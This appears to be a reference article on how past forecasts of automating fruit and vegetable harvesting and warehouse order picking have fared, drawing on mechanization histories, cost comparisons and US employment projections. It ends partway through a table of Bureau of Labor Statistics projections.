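# The track record of forecasts for automating harvesting and warehouse work

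## What was forecast, and how a forecast can be scored

Since the 1960s, agricultural engineers, government statisticians, company executives and artificial intelligence researchers have predicted that machines would soon take over gathering crops and collecting goods in warehouses to fill customers' orders. Both jobs attract such predictions because they use a great deal of paid labor. Labor makes up about 38.5% of variable costs in US fruit growing, according to *Mechanization Efforts in Fruit Harvesting* (Vougioukas, Karkee and colleagues, 2025). *Design and control of warehouse order picking* (de Koster, Le-Duc and Roodbergen, 2007) puts the collecting of orders at as much as 55% of warehouse operating expense. Judging the predictions fairly requires some knowledge of the work, because a prediction's accuracy depends heavily on which part of a job the machine does.

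### The work, movement by movement

The US Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (1991), an official catalogue of jobs, describes the fruit picker's work step by step. The picker carries a ladder, drop cloth or bucket to the plant, sets it in place, and selects fruit by size, shape and color. The picker then grasps the fruit, twists and pulls it or snips the stem, and lays it in a bag, bucket or tray without damaging the fruit or plant. Full containers go into a larger bin. The picker does much of this while standing on a ladder, stooping, or crawling along a row. The department gave the job its lowest rating for reasoning.

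That rating applies to people. "Selects" and "grasps" involve a lot of skill that people hardly notice they have. *Damage–Safety Trade-Offs in the Transition of Apple Harvesting Methods* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how apple pickers judge each fruit's maturity, color and signs of pests, and adjust the force and angle of their grip by touch as they work the apple loose. Pickers still bruise some of the crop, and the bruises may show only in storage.

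A warehouse order picker reads an order, walks or drives to the right shelf, finds the product, takes the number ordered and moves on to the next product. De Koster and colleagues reproduce a textbook breakdown of the picker's time: 50% traveling, 20% searching, 15% picking, 10% setting up and 5% everything else. The same percentages appear in Georgia Tech's *Order Picking Systems*, so they are probably a rule of thumb.

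Workers spend half of their time moving about, which a machine can do for them. In a goods-to-person system, machines bring shelves or bins to a standing worker without handling the products themselves. (De Koster and colleagues use the older term "parts-to-picker".) *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) describes such a station at the online grocer Ocado. The employee receives a shopping list, a bin arrives holding one type of grocery, the employee moves the required number into a delivery bag, and the next bin arrives. If such a system removed all the traveling and searching, the remaining work would take 30% of the original time, and one worker could handle a little over three times as many items. Real stations involve some waiting, so the actual gain would be smaller.

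The remaining task is item picking, which means taking single products out of mixed stock. Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016) show why this is awkward for a robot in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*. In the 2015 contest, each robot had 20 minutes to take twelve listed products from a shelf. The organizers drew on a set of 25 ordinary products that varied in difficulty. The robot had to tilt a box of crackers to get it out of its bin. Most sensors failed on a pencil cup made of black wire mesh. Paperback books could fall open in mid-air and catch on the shelf. The rubber duck sometimes came in a plastic bag, which made a large difference to the vision software.

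Roughly speaking, machines are good at carrying, lifting, shaking and digging, and much worse at finding, judging, grasping and placing. A potato harvester, for example, does not need to locate the potatoes. It scoops up the plant with the soil beneath it and carries everything up a chain of steel links, through which the loose dirt falls (Huffman, 2012, *The Status of Labor-saving Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting*). *CARVS* (2026), a paper on routing warehouse robots, has robots carry the totes but still assigns picking and packing to people, because current grippers cannot handle every product reliably.

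The division between "hard" and easier tasks is rough and changes over time. Robin, the Amazon robot in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025), lifts packages from untidy piles on a conveyor. The robot in *Stow* (2025) places products into crowded fabric bins, and had done so more than 500,000 times in a working warehouse, with a success rate above 85%. Grasping and placing are both "hard" tasks, but how hard they are depends on the range of objects and on how many failures the warehouse can tolerate.

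In the field, the equivalent question is whether a machine can harvest the crop without choosing what to pick. Once-over harvesting takes the whole crop in a single pass, ripe or not. UC ANR (2013), the University of California's farm advisory service, lists the crops that suit this method in a chapter that cites nothing later than 1995. Soil cushions root vegetables, shells protect nuts, and canning tomatoes reach the cannery before the damage matters much. In selective harvesting, pickers take only the ripe fruit and return later for the rest. Fresh strawberries need this because they ripen unevenly. Florida's late-season Valencia oranges are even harder to harvest by machine because, as Huffman notes, the tree bears this season's ripe fruit and next season's young fruit at the same time.

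Growers can sometimes replace repeated picking with a single harvest. Hand pickers used to go over pickling cucumbers several times, and in the 1950s their work made up as much as half the cost of production. A single machine pass over more densely planted fields cut that share to a quarter, according to Invention & Technology's *Once-Over Mechanical Harvesting of Cucumbers*. So forecasting a harvesting machine often also means forecasting how growers will breed and plant the crop.

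Where the crop cannot change, a robot has to work fruit by fruit. Vougioukas and colleagues split the job into detecting a fruit, reaching it, detaching it, withdrawing the arm and conveying the fruit to a bin. Two numbers describe the result. The harvest success rate, H, is the share of target fruit that the robot picks as intended, and the cycle time, T, is the number of seconds it needs for one pick:

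H = η(detect) × η(reach) × η(detach) × η(withdraw) × η(convey)

T = t(detect) + t(reach) + t(detach) + t(withdraw)

Each η is the fraction of fruit that survives that step, and each t is the time the step takes. Conveying adds nothing to T because the arm can start on the next fruit meanwhile. The job is so demanding because H is the product of all five fractions. If every step is at 95%, H is only 77%. For H to reach 95%, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

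### Four claims in one sentence

"Robots will soon pick our fruit" can mean at least four things:

1. Capability: a machine can do the task.
2. Availability: a machine that does the task is on sale.
3. Adoption: machines do a given share of the work.
4. Employment: fewer people have jobs doing it.

People who make or quote forecasts often switch between different milestones, such as a working demonstration and commercial adoption, which can be decades apart. Researchers showed almost 40 years ago that a camera and a robot arm could pick fruit from a tree, yet in 2025 Vougioukas and colleagues knew of no robot that tree-fruit growers had adopted commercially.

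A machine on sale may also have few buyers. Several companies built shakers for Florida's orange groves, but according to Huffman, machines never harvested more than about 7% of the acreage. They reached that share in the 2008/09 season, before growers began to give them up. The shakers damaged trees, regulators had not approved a chemical to loosen the fruit, and a disease had left many trees too weak for rough handling. More generally, growers keep using hand labor as long as they can hire workers when they need them at a reasonable cost, according to a paper from the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favors lower immigration.

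The adoption claim needs a denominator, such as a crop, a task or an industry's sites. Adoption share is the part of that total handled by machines that routinely do paid work, which excludes demonstrations and pilots. Huffman cites an estimate that machines harvested 55% of US fruit production in 2000. AIFS's *Research Directions for High-Performance Harvesting Robots* (2024), from a food-systems institute at the University of California, Davis, gives the machine-harvested share of the apples people eat as close to zero. Both figures can be right because machines harvest mostly fruit for processing. Anyone who forecasts "the fruit harvest" without saying which fruit can therefore later cite whichever figure supports the forecast.

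Employment is the outcome least directly tied to what the machine can do. Suppose a consultant announces in 2010 that robots will take over order picking in some country by 2020. The forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it names, is ten years. In 2010 the country's warehouses ship 100 million items a year, and 1,000 pickers handle 100,000 items each. By 2020 a robot can pick every product on the shelves, and two firms sell it, so the consultant was right about capability and availability. Robots now pick 40% of all items, but the consultant never gave a threshold for "taking over", so it is unclear whether that is enough. Shoppers have also doubled their orders, to 200 million items. People pick the other 120 million, which takes 1,200 pickers at the old pace. The number of pickers has therefore risen, although the forecast implied it would fall.

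Write D for the number of items, s for the share that robots pick and p for the items one person picks in a year. The number of human pickers is then

N = D × (1 − s) / p

With D doubled and p unchanged, N falls below its old level only if s exceeds one half. Growth in demand adds jobs while machines reduce the labor needed per unit, which economists call the scale effect. The robots did replace labor, since the warehouses would have needed 2,000 pickers without them. Employment was 800 lower than it would have been without robots but 200 higher than before demand doubled, so a forecaster should say which baseline is meant.

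A forecast of fewer pickers can also come true without any new machine. UC ANR suggests that high labor costs may push a crop abroad instead of bringing in machines, in which case the harvest jobs disappear. An occupation also covers more than one task. The US government's job database, O*NET OnLine, lists advising customers, attaching price tags and receiving deliveries among the tasks of stockers and order fillers, and a robot that only picks items does none of these.

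### Scoring

A forecast is resolved once its date has passed and someone can check the outcome. Scoring it means using the original wording to decide which of the four claims it makes, and for which crop, task and place, then comparing that claim with the evidence for the date it named. If the wording allows two readings, it is fairest to score both. Marking a forecast only as "wrong" leaves out how far off it was. If someone in 1990 forecast a machine for 2000 and it came in 2010, the machine was ten years late and the wait was twice as long as predicted. If it still has not come by 2026, the error is at least 26 years.

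Forecasts that give probabilities must be scored differently, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. The usual measure is the Brier score, (q − o)², where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 90% to an event that did not happen scores 0.81, and someone who gave it 50% scores 0.25. It takes an average over many forecasts to begin to separate good judgment from luck.

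A forecast should not be scored before its due date, however unlikely it looks, because adoption can speed up quickly. According to Huffman, California growers of processing tomatoes bought 75 mechanical harvesters in 1964 and 250 in 1965, together enough for about a quarter of the crop, and within five years machines were harvesting 95% of it. Anyone who had marked down an optimistic forecast in 1964 because so few machines were in the fields would have been wrong. Before the due date, one can still check any intermediate milestones the forecaster named and calculate how fast adoption would have to grow for the forecast to come true.

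Some forecasts give no date. Vougioukas and colleagues expect robotic harvesting to become economically feasible for different fruits "in the near future" if labor costs keep rising or the supply of seasonal workers becomes uncertain enough. This is reasonable in a review, but without a date nobody can ever show it to be false. The condition is less of a problem, because a scorer can count the forecast only if the condition is met. The missing date has no good fix. A scorer can read "near future" as, say, ten years, but the score then depends partly on that choice and should be kept separate from the scores of forecasts that named a year.

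Choosing which forecasts to score matters as much as the scoring rules. The forecasts people remember are a biased sample, because confident predictions that failed make good anecdotes and correct ones soon seem obvious. Suppose that 60 of 100 forecasts come true, and that people recall one in ten of the successes and half of the failures. They recall 6 hits and 20 misses, and conclude that forecasters are right 23% of the time when the true figure is 60%. Other distortions make forecasters look more accurate than they were. Companies that fail stop publicizing their old timetables, so their missed forecasts drop out of the sample. People also rarely collect predictions that a machine would not arrive. The best protection is to pick a whole series, such as every edition of an official projection or every answer to a survey, before looking at any outcomes.

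The forecasts about harvesting and warehouse work come in these main kinds:

- From the 1960s: expert studies of which fruit and vegetable crops machines would harvest next, mostly about capability and adoption.
- From the 1960s: official projections of employment by occupation.
- From the 1960s: dated public predictions by individual researchers, usually about capability.
- From the 2010s: automation-risk scores, which estimate how likely an occupation is to be automatable and are not forecasts of its employment, though readers often take them that way.
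- From the 2010s: surveys that ask AI researchers when machines will be able to do particular tasks.
- From the 2010s: timetables from robot makers and their customers, and market forecasts of robot sales, about availability and adoption.

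## Expert studies of the fruit and vegetable harvest

In the late 1960s American agricultural engineers and economists began to forecast that machines would soon harvest most fruit and vegetables. Machines had just taken over the harvest of California's processing tomatoes, which are used for ketchup and paste, and the experts expected other crops to follow. Whether the tomato was a fair guide to other crops depends on what it took to mechanize it.

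### Tomatoes, cherries and prunes

The work began around 1950 at the University of California, Davis. Jack Hanna, a plant breeder, wanted a vine that set its fruit all at once and tomatoes tough enough to survive rough handling (Miyao and Hartsough, 2010, *History of Mechanized Harvesting of Processing Tomatoes in California*). Coby Lorenzen, an engineer, designed a machine to suit them. According to Huffman, the harvester cut the plants at soil level and lifted them into a shaker, which separated the fruit from the vines. Twelve workers rode on the machine and picked out green tomatoes and lumps of soil.

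Canneries also had to switch from accepting tomatoes in 50-pound boxes to accepting them in 12.5-ton truckloads, as the agricultural economist Philip Martin (2024) explains in *Can U.S. Farm Workers Be Replaced by Machines?* At about $80 a ton, a grower loses $2 when a cannery rejects a box and $1,000 when it rejects a truckload, so disputes over quality could have slowed the machine's adoption. Government-run stations settled these disputes by testing random samples. Loads later grew to 26 tons, and canneries flushed the fruit out of the trailers with water, according to *Tomato Harvesting, Post-Harvest Handling and Transportation*. Growers had to specialize to pay for the machines, and hundreds of farmers with hundreds of acres of tomatoes each replaced the thousands who had grown a few acres each.

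The Davis team needed 12 years to get from the first research to a machine on the market, according to UC ANR's *What it Takes to Successfully Introduce Mechanization of Harvest*. The timing was lucky, because in 1964 the US government ended the Bracero Program, which had brought Mexican guest workers to American farms since 1942. Roy Bainer, the dean of engineering at Davis, wrote in a 1969 paper printed with Sims's *Introduction to the Symposium* that Mexican workers had been picking about 85% of the processing tomatoes. He was almost certain that growers would still have been picking by hand if labor had stayed plentiful. After the program ended, growers adopted the machine within about five years, but only because the research was already done. Counting from 1950, the change took nearly two decades.

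The best-known figures on the labor saved come from *Alternatives to Immigrant Labor?* by Sarig, Thompson and Brown (2000). The Center for Immigration Studies, which campaigns for lower immigration, published both this paper and Martin's, so the claims about immigrant workers in both papers need checking against other sources. The tomato figures in Sarig, Thompson and Brown are sound, apart from an error in the units. California's output rose from 2.3 million tons in the early 1960s to more than 10 million, while total labor fell from 13.5 million hours to about 3.8 million. They give the labor needed for hand harvesting as five hours per acre, but this must mean per ton, because 13.5 million hours for 2.3 million tons is 5.9 hours a ton, and Huffman's figure is 5.3.

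The first machines cut harvest labor only to 2.9 hours a ton, a saving of 45%, because they still carried a sorting crew. Electronic color sorters arrived in the mid-1970s and replaced most of the crew. By 1990 harvesting took 0.4 hours a ton, according to CDFA, California's agriculture department. Total hours therefore fell by 72% even though the crop more than quadrupled. At the rate before the machines, 10 million tons would have taken about 59 million hours of work.

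Growers mechanized the tart cherry and prune harvests almost as fast. Sarig and colleagues report that machines harvested less than 10% of each crop when the Bracero Program ended and more than 80% six to eight years later. A machine shook the tree, and a padded frame caught the fruit. Each worker harvested at least ten times as much as before. Both crops went to processors, so bruising mattered little, and ripe plums come off the tree easily.

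Some forecasts from this period were too pessimistic about machines. Before the Bracero Program ended, Martin reports, Congress heard testimony that ketchup would become a luxury without braceros. The witnesses treated hand picking as the only way to bring in the crop, but within a few years hardly anyone was picking processing tomatoes by hand. L. S. Fife, an economist at the farm-machinery maker International Harvester, wrongly assumed that hand labor would stay scarce. In Time's *Toward the Square Tomato*, which cites sales figures for 1966, he predicted that crops unsuited to machines would become expensive delicacies. Strawberries are still picked by hand, yet they make up more than half of the $8 billion that American consumers spend on berries each year.

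### The forecasts of 1969 and 1970

In 1969 the journal HortScience published a symposium on mechanization, with specialists in growing, breeding, engineering and processing. In the introduction, Sims used expert judgment to extend the trend of the previous five years, predicting that "several additional crops" would probably be mechanized within the next five. The forecast was probably right, since mechanical harvesting soon spread from tart cherries to sweet cherries for processing, and a grape harvester was already licensed for production. But it was unlikely to fail, because Sims did not name the crops or give an adoption share.

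Bainer was more careful in the same issue. Engineers had built prototype harvesters for lettuce and asparagus, and the newest lettuce sensor used gamma rays to measure how dense a head was. Nobody was using the machines, because growers could still recruit enough workers. If that changed, Bainer expected interest in them to appear "overnight". Time's reporter had listed the same two machines among the advances likely to come next, without mentioning that interest in them depended on a labor shortage. More than half a century later, according to Martin, growers are hiring guest workers to cut iceberg lettuce by hand.

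The boldest forecast came from a study for the US Department of Labor. Burton Cargill and George Rossmiller edited its three volumes for Michigan State University. All three were titled *Fruit and Vegetable Harvest Mechanization*, and they covered technological implications (1969), manpower implications (1969) and policy implications (1970). The study grew out of a technical seminar in December 1968, and its contributors judged the outlook crop by crop. According to Martin, the researchers concluded that most of the new machines would succeed and that within a decade farms would no longer need seasonal workers. They urged the government to start retraining the workers for other jobs.

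The forecast, as Martin reports it, failed badly, though Martin summarizes three volumes by many contributors in one sentence, and individual chapters may well have been more cautious. By 1976 the average labor needed to harvest an acre of fruit, nuts or vegetables had fallen by only 20%, according to Sarig and colleagues. In 2000 they counted about 20 vegetable crops and 25 fruit crops that still had no workable harvesting machine. Even in Michigan, where the study was produced, mechanization reduced the need for seasonal workers but did not end it, according to the Julian Samora Research Institute at Michigan State. The forecast covered ten years, to about 1980, and is now at least 46 years late.

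The forecast seemed plausible at the time. The bracero workers had gone, and in 1966 the United Farm Workers union had won table-grape pickers a 40% raise in a single year. Public and private laboratories were developing many machines at once. A Michigan State thesis by Elterich, *Labor Use for Michigan Agriculture 1959 with Projections for 1970-75*, made a milder forecast from similar trends. Elterich expected the labor needed on the state's fruit farms to drop by a third in spring and fall and by half in midsummer.

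Timing was one problem, because even if a new project had gone as well as the tomato project, research begun in 1968 would not have put a machine on sale until 1980, and growers would then have needed about five more years to adopt it. Some projects had begun earlier. According to Bainer, soon after the Second World War engineers at Davis had drawn up a list of crops to mechanize. The list is a useful test because they chose the crops before anyone knew which would succeed.

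| Crop on the Davis list | Later state of the harvest | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes (processing) | Almost all by machine within about five years of 1964 | Huffman |
| Prunes | Over 80% by machine within eight years of 1964 | Sarig and colleagues |
| Walnuts | All by machine by 2000 | Sarig and colleagues |
| Wine grapes | 90% by machine in California | Martin |
| Raisin grapes | A third by machine in California | Martin |
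| Peaches | Machines on a very small scale in 2000 | Sarig and colleagues |
| Olives | Machines on a very small scale in 2000 | Sarig and colleagues |
| Lettuce | Mostly by hand | Martin |
| Asparagus | No workable machine in 2000 | Sarig and colleagues |

Machines took over the harvest of four of the nine crops, or five if a third of the raisins counts. That is a respectable record for a research program, but far below what would have been needed to do away with seasonal workers. The 1968 seminar met just as mechanization was succeeding with the easier crops on the list.

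Raisins show how long a shift to machine harvesting can remain incomplete. In the 1970s the Davis geneticist Harold Olmo was breeding a grape that would dry on the vine. He said in Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land* that this might lead to machines that would "eliminate all hand harvest labor". Raisin harvesting machines are now on the market, but many growers are over 60 and own small vineyards. Instead of paying for new vines and trellises, many are switching to almonds, which machines already harvest.

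### Workers, lawsuits and research money

Growers' interest in new machines faded in the 1970s as workers became easier to find again. According to Martin, peso devaluations pushed more Mexicans north to look for work while Americans were buying more fresh produce. Farmers responded by planting more of the crops that needed hand labor, as they had under the Bracero Program, according to Rural Migration News' *Mexican Braceros and US Farm Workers* (2020). The forecasters had in effect assumed that the mix of crops would stay constant, but cheap labor increases the share of the harvest that machines cannot do.

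Political opposition grew at the same time, driven partly by forecasts of lost jobs. *Labor's Dwindling Harvest*, a 1978 California study, projected the job losses that would follow from mechanizing 13 fruit and vegetable crops. Critics at state budget hearings attacked the University of California for developing labor-saving machines when unemployment was high. In 1979 opponents sued the university for spending public money on the tomato harvester, which they said put people out of work and helped only large producers. That year the university created a Small Farm Center in response to the bad publicity, according to UC Davis. The court eventually dismissed all but one charge, and the university had to add a public-interest representative to the committee that reviewed its projects.

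Also in 1979, the US Secretary of Agriculture, Bob Bergland, said he would not put federal money into projects that reduced the need for farm labor. Sarig and colleagues blame this policy for gradually ending public research on harvesting. By 2000, they write, the Department of Agriculture had only one project left, and it was poorly funded. The forecasts of displaced workers may therefore have helped prevent that displacement by alarming the people who could stop the research.

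The account so far relies heavily on two papers from an organization with a stake in the immigration debate, but other sources agree with much of it. *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, an article in the farm-economics magazine Choices, also attributes the weak incentive for mechanization to a ready supply of immigrant workers. NIMSS's *Integrated Systems Research and Development in Automation and Sensors*, an outline for a joint research project, dates the halt in equipment development to when people began to examine its effect on migrant workers. *Mechanical Harvesting* (Whitney, 2006), a history of Florida's citrus machines, confirms that federal policy led to deep cuts in research funding in the late 1970s.

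The policy probably caused only part of the delay. Growers were leaving the lettuce and asparagus machines unused in 1969, ten years before Bergland's statement, so plentiful labor was enough to stop adoption on its own. Sarig and colleagues also note that most of the recent work on harvesting machines had taken place outside the United States, and that the resulting robots still cost more than conventional harvesting and missed 20 to 30% of the crop. More American funding might have brought some machines forward by several years, but it is hard to believe that it would have made the 1970 forecast correct.

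The Center's introduction to the 2000 paper attributes the stall after 1980 to the large supply of farm workers, "many of them illegal", and to federal policy. In the paper itself, Sarig and colleagues mention both, but call damage to the produce the most important obstacle for fresh fruit and vegetables. When a machine shakes an apple tree, the apples hit branches and each other on the way down. Growers harvested apples for processing this way in the 1970s, but the bruised fruit rotted in storage, and processors had to pay workers to trim it. Shaking also brings down ripe and unripe fruit together, and the loss of foreign workers would not have solved either problem.

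*United States Fruit and Vegetable Harvest Mechanization and Labor Use Projections*, published in HortScience in 1985, made forecasts to 1990. That whole period fell between 1980 and 1995, when growers had enough workers and little reason to change, so any projection that continued the pace of mechanization from 1960 to 1975 would have been too high. Citing works from 1979, 1980 and 1985, two of them by Brown, Sarig and colleagues write that experts in their field had predicted a steady increase in the acreage and number of crops harvested by machine, and that it "did not materialize".

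### Florida's oranges

Sarig and colleagues warned that past predictions about harvesting had "always proven to be wrong", and then made a fairly optimistic one about Florida. They expected that within ten years machines could cut the cost of harvesting oranges for juice by 25 to 75% and raise each worker's output three to fifteen times. They also expected more growers to adopt the machines as the labor supply shrank. They based their forecast on field results from a program that Florida's growers had started in 1995. Brown, one of the three forecasters, had been in charge of that program from the start, according to Whitney, so he was predicting the success of his own project.

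Florida had already tried once. Researchers had worked on orange-picking machines since the late 1950s, and they judged each one by how much of the crop a grower would get compared with hand picking, both now and in the following year. If r is the share of fruit that the machine removes and y is the share of the next crop lost because of the shaking, then

harvesting efficiency = r × (1 − y)

A machine that removes 90% of the fruit but reduces the next crop by 10% has an efficiency of 81%. Late-season shaking of Valencia oranges, which made up about half of Florida's production, also brought down young fruit and cut the following crop by up to 40%. With 90% removal, a 40% loss gives an efficiency of 54%.

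Chemicals that loosen ripe fruit improved the results, raising efficiency from about 66% to between 80 and 85% in one trial with Valencias. But the chemicals often failed in cool weather or when rain fell within two hours of spraying. Regulators cleared one of the two chemicals in 1973, but it damaged young Valencia fruit, and the other never got full approval. Machine harvesting peaked in 1974–75 at 220,000 boxes of oranges, while Florida's whole citrus crop a few years later was 284 million boxes. None of the systems paid for itself, and the research had ended by the mid-1980s, after the federal cuts and several severe freezes.

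The second attempt went better for a while. Machines harvested 1% of Florida's orange acreage in 1998–99 and almost 8% in 2008–09, according to state figures in FreshPlaza's *Citrus industry turns away from mechanical harvest*. The share then fell to 2% within three years, whereas another decade of growth at the earlier rate would have brought it to about 60%. The cause was citrus greening, the disease that had left many trees too weak for shaking. It also reduced the fruit on each acre, so the cost of a machine was spread over fewer boxes. The University of Florida's *Mechanical Harvesting*, a UF/IFAS web page updated in May 2026, describes machine harvesting as unlikely to be profitable under present conditions.

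The forecast of 2000 may have been sound as a claim about capability, because Sarig and colleagues wrote about the savings that would be "possible". The adoption they expected began, but greening then reversed it. Nobody could fairly have expected them to predict the disease, though freezes, a chemical ban and a change in federal policy had each upset earlier plans for the same crop. A forecaster looking at forty years of that history could have allowed for another shock of some kind.

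They were also wrong about the labor supply, which they described as shrinking every year. According to Martin, illegal immigration provided ample farm labor until the recession of 2008–09. Their forecast for fresh fruit was much more accurate. They thought machines were unlikely to harvest any fresh fruit except cranberries commercially in the near future "unless some drastic changes occur".

### Fresh fruit "in the next few years"

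Ten years later Wallace Huffman, an economist at Iowa State University, was more hopeful. He reviewed the machines that researchers and manufacturers were testing and was surprised by the progress. In *The status of labor-saving mechanization in fruits and vegetables* (2010), he expected commercial sales of harvesters for fresh sweet cherries, apples and berries "in the next few years". He attached no condition to that forecast, but said adoption would speed up if workers became scarce or wages jumped.

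Test results gave Huffman some grounds for this. One machine for cherries and apples used padded arms to bump the branches and soft conveyors to carry the fruit away. In trials it cut harvest labor costs for sweet cherries by 80 to 90% and damaged the fruit less than hand-picking did. A berry harvester called the Black Ice loosened ripe fruit with jets of air, without touching the bush, so it could make several passes as more berries ripened. By 2012 Huffman described both machines as being in the final stages of testing.

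If "the next few years" is read generously as ten, the deadline was 2020. The forecast failed for apples. Machines that pick fresh apples selectively were still in development in 2024, according to Martin, and pickers were working from ladders and platforms. A study of apples, blueberries, strawberries, broccoli, lettuce and almonds, reported in the trade publication Produce Blue Book, found that harvest automation for fresh produce was still limited. Of the six crops, only almonds were almost entirely mechanized.

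Automation has come closer to succeeding with blueberries. Growers can buy machines that harvest them for 20 cents a pound or less, compared with about 50 cents by hand. Many still pick by hand because the machines pick more unripe berries and yield fewer that are good enough to sell fresh. Fresh berries bring the grower about $2 a pound and frozen ones less than $1. At those prices, a machine that saves 30 cents a pound loses money if it shifts more than about 30% of the berries from the fresh to the frozen market, even before counting the price of the machine.

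Huffman erred on apples by giving too little weight to the obstacles to selling a machine that had done well in trials. The cherry and apple machine needs short trees trained into a Y shape, so most growers would have to replant. It also leaves the cherries without stems, which shoppers would have to accept. Huffman mentioned both obstacles but treated the test results as more important. *The U.S. Produce Industry and Labor*, a Department of Agriculture study by Calvin and Martin (2010), took the safer approach of examining how the growers of each crop might respond if labor costs rose.

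### How far the forecasts depended on scarce labor

Bainer, Huffman, and Sarig and colleagues all made their forecasts of the adoption of harvesting machines conditional on a shortage of workers, but the 1969–70 study, in Martin's summary, did not. The conditional forecasts were therefore never properly tested in the years when labor was plentiful.

Wartime sugar beets are good evidence that a labor shortage can lead to mechanization quickly. California growers expected to run out of workers and cut their acreage from 170,000 to 70,000 in 1942. A crude harvester was available by the next year. It cut the tops off the beets badly, but processors accepted them, and by the end of the war machines were harvesting the entire crop. Bainer points out that, as with the tomato, researchers had started about ten years earlier.

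Cotton growers switched to machine picking without any labor shortage. The savings were still small in 1948, when Fortune's *The machine and the farm* described a test in Mississippi in which machine picking cost about $7 a bale against nearly $38 by hand. Dirt in the cotton and losses in the field offset $26 of the difference, leaving the farmer only about $4. A study of 63 machines in California then found a total cost, including such losses, of $25.76 a bale against $45.00 by hand, and most growers there soon bought machines. This left grape growers short of workers, because many cotton pickers used to arrive a few weeks early to pick grapes and stopped coming when there was no more cotton to pick. The grape growers then asked the university for a machine of their own.

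A labor shortage does not always lead growers to use machines. After 2008, fewer Mexicans crossed the border illegally, and farm wages rose faster than other wages. Raisin and blueberry growers turned to machines, but growers of lettuce, strawberries and table grapes brought in more workers on H-2A visas, the current US visa for temporary farm workers. Other producers lost market share to imports, which now supply about 60% of the country's fresh fruit. Growers mechanized when a machine was nearly ready and buyers would accept the produce it harvested. Otherwise, they looked for other workers or gave up part of the market.

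A forecaster who makes adoption depend on scarce labor therefore has to estimate how likely the scarcity is:

P(adoption) = P(scarce) × P(adoption if scarce) + P(plentiful) × P(adoption if plentiful)

Suppose an engineer in 1970 thinks growers are 90% likely to buy a lettuce harvester if workers are scarce, but only 10% likely if workers are plentiful. If the chance of scarcity is 30%, the overall probability that growers buy it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%. Reporting only the 90% figure, without the condition, would make the purchase seem much more likely than the engineer thinks it is.

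Johnson and Zahara (1977), in *Mechanical Harvesting and Packing of Iceberg Lettuce*, avoided the problem by not predicting adoption at all. They calculated that if machine cutting reached a quarter of the crop, full-time lettuce jobs would fall by 7.8%. Glenn Zepp, an economist at the US Department of Agriculture, did try to estimate both parts. Zepp (1973), in *Wages, Mechanization, and Employment in Harvesting Florida Tomatoes*, studied tomatoes that growers sold fresh. Florida was losing the winter market to Mexico, and engineers had adapted a processing-tomato harvester to compete. Zepp worked out the cost per ton at different minimum wages:

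| Minimum hourly wage | Hand picking, per ton | Machine, per ton |
|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | $28.00 | $32.57 |
| $1.60 | $31.70 | $32.17 |
| $1.90 | $35.39 | $31.78 |
| $2.20 | $39.09 | $31.39 |

In Zepp's estimates, the cost of machine harvesting falls slightly as wages rise. This is because Zepp counted the tomatoes the machine wasted as a cost but subtracted what the grower would have paid to pick and pack them by hand, a saving that grows with wages. Machine and hand harvesting cost the same at a minimum wage of about $1.64, and the Senate had just passed a bill to raise the farm minimum to $2.20 within about three years.

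Zepp forecast that machines would harvest at most 10% of Florida's fresh tomatoes in the next four to six years, although on cost alone he could have predicted a switch as rapid as California's. He expected many growers to wait for others to make the first mistakes. A grower who owned a machine would still have to pay for it if the crop failed, and in an irregular winter, fields planted two weeks apart could ripen together, leaving more tomatoes than the equipment could handle. Above all, he saw no reason to expect a large change in the number of people available to pick.

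Zepp's ceiling almost certainly held. In 2000, Sarig and colleagues still listed fresh tomatoes among the crops that needed a new harvesting method. According to UF/IFAS, the Florida Tomato Committee estimated that about 33,000 workers picked the state's 31,500 acres of tomatoes by hand in 2013, forty years after the forecast.

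## Employment projections and automation-risk scores

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's agency for employment data, starts with the whole economy and works down to the number of jobs in each occupation ten years ahead. Zepp and the other farm experts instead started with a machine and asked how many growers would use it. The Bureau treats machines as only one of several influences on employment and does not predict when a machine will be able to do the work. Its projections can therefore be wrong about jobs for reasons unrelated to robots.

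### From the whole economy to one occupation

The Bureau has kept the same basic method since the late 1970s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections*, a chapter of its methods handbook, describes six steps:

1. Analysts take the Census Bureau's population projections and estimate how many people in each group will work or look for work.
2. They feed that labor force into a model of the national economy, which assumes full employment in the target year.
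3. They divide the projected spending among products.
4. They calculate how much each industry must produce to supply those products, including what industries buy from one another.
5. They estimate how many workers each industry needs for that output.
6. They divide each industry's workers among occupations.

The fourth step uses a matrix equation:

g = D(I − BD)⁻¹e

Here e is the final demand for each product, B is the amount of each product that an industry uses per dollar of its output, D is each industry's share in making each product, I is the identity matrix, and g is the output of every industry. The inverse adds up the whole chain of suppliers behind a purchase. In the Bureau's example, analysts assign $10 of a $20 sweater purchase to textiles and $10 to retail trade. Spending on goods is thus converted into projected output, and then jobs, in the industries that sell and move them.

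Machines come in at the last two steps. The equation for an industry's workers includes a time trend that stands for technological change. Analysts then read articles, interview experts and adjust an occupation's share of the industry's jobs if they expect equipment to take over some of its tasks. If E(i) is employment in industry i and a(o, i) is the share of those jobs in occupation o, the total for the occupation is

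N(o) = Σ E(i) × a(o, i)

Suppose the warehousing industry has 1 million jobs, and 300,000 of them (30%) are for order fillers. If analysts expect the industry to grow to 1.2 million jobs and robots to cut the order fillers' share to 27%, they would project 324,000 order fillers, an 8% increase, even though they expect robots to do more of the work.

### The projections for 2008 to 2018

Michael Handel (2022) compared the Bureau's projections for 2008 to 2018 with what happened in 27 occupations that widely cited works on automation had used as examples of threatened jobs. The Bureau's own journal published the article, *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*. Four of the occupations are relevant to farm and warehouse work. The last column shows how far actual employment in 2018 was above or below the projection.

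| Occupation | Jobs in 2008 | Projected change | Actual change | Difference in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand freight and stock laborers | 2,317,000 | −0.8% | +27.5% | +655,000 |
| Farmworkers and agricultural equipment operators | 783,000 | −2.4% | +9.3% | +91,000 |
| Stockers and order fillers | 1,859,000 | +7.2% | +10.6% | +63,000 |
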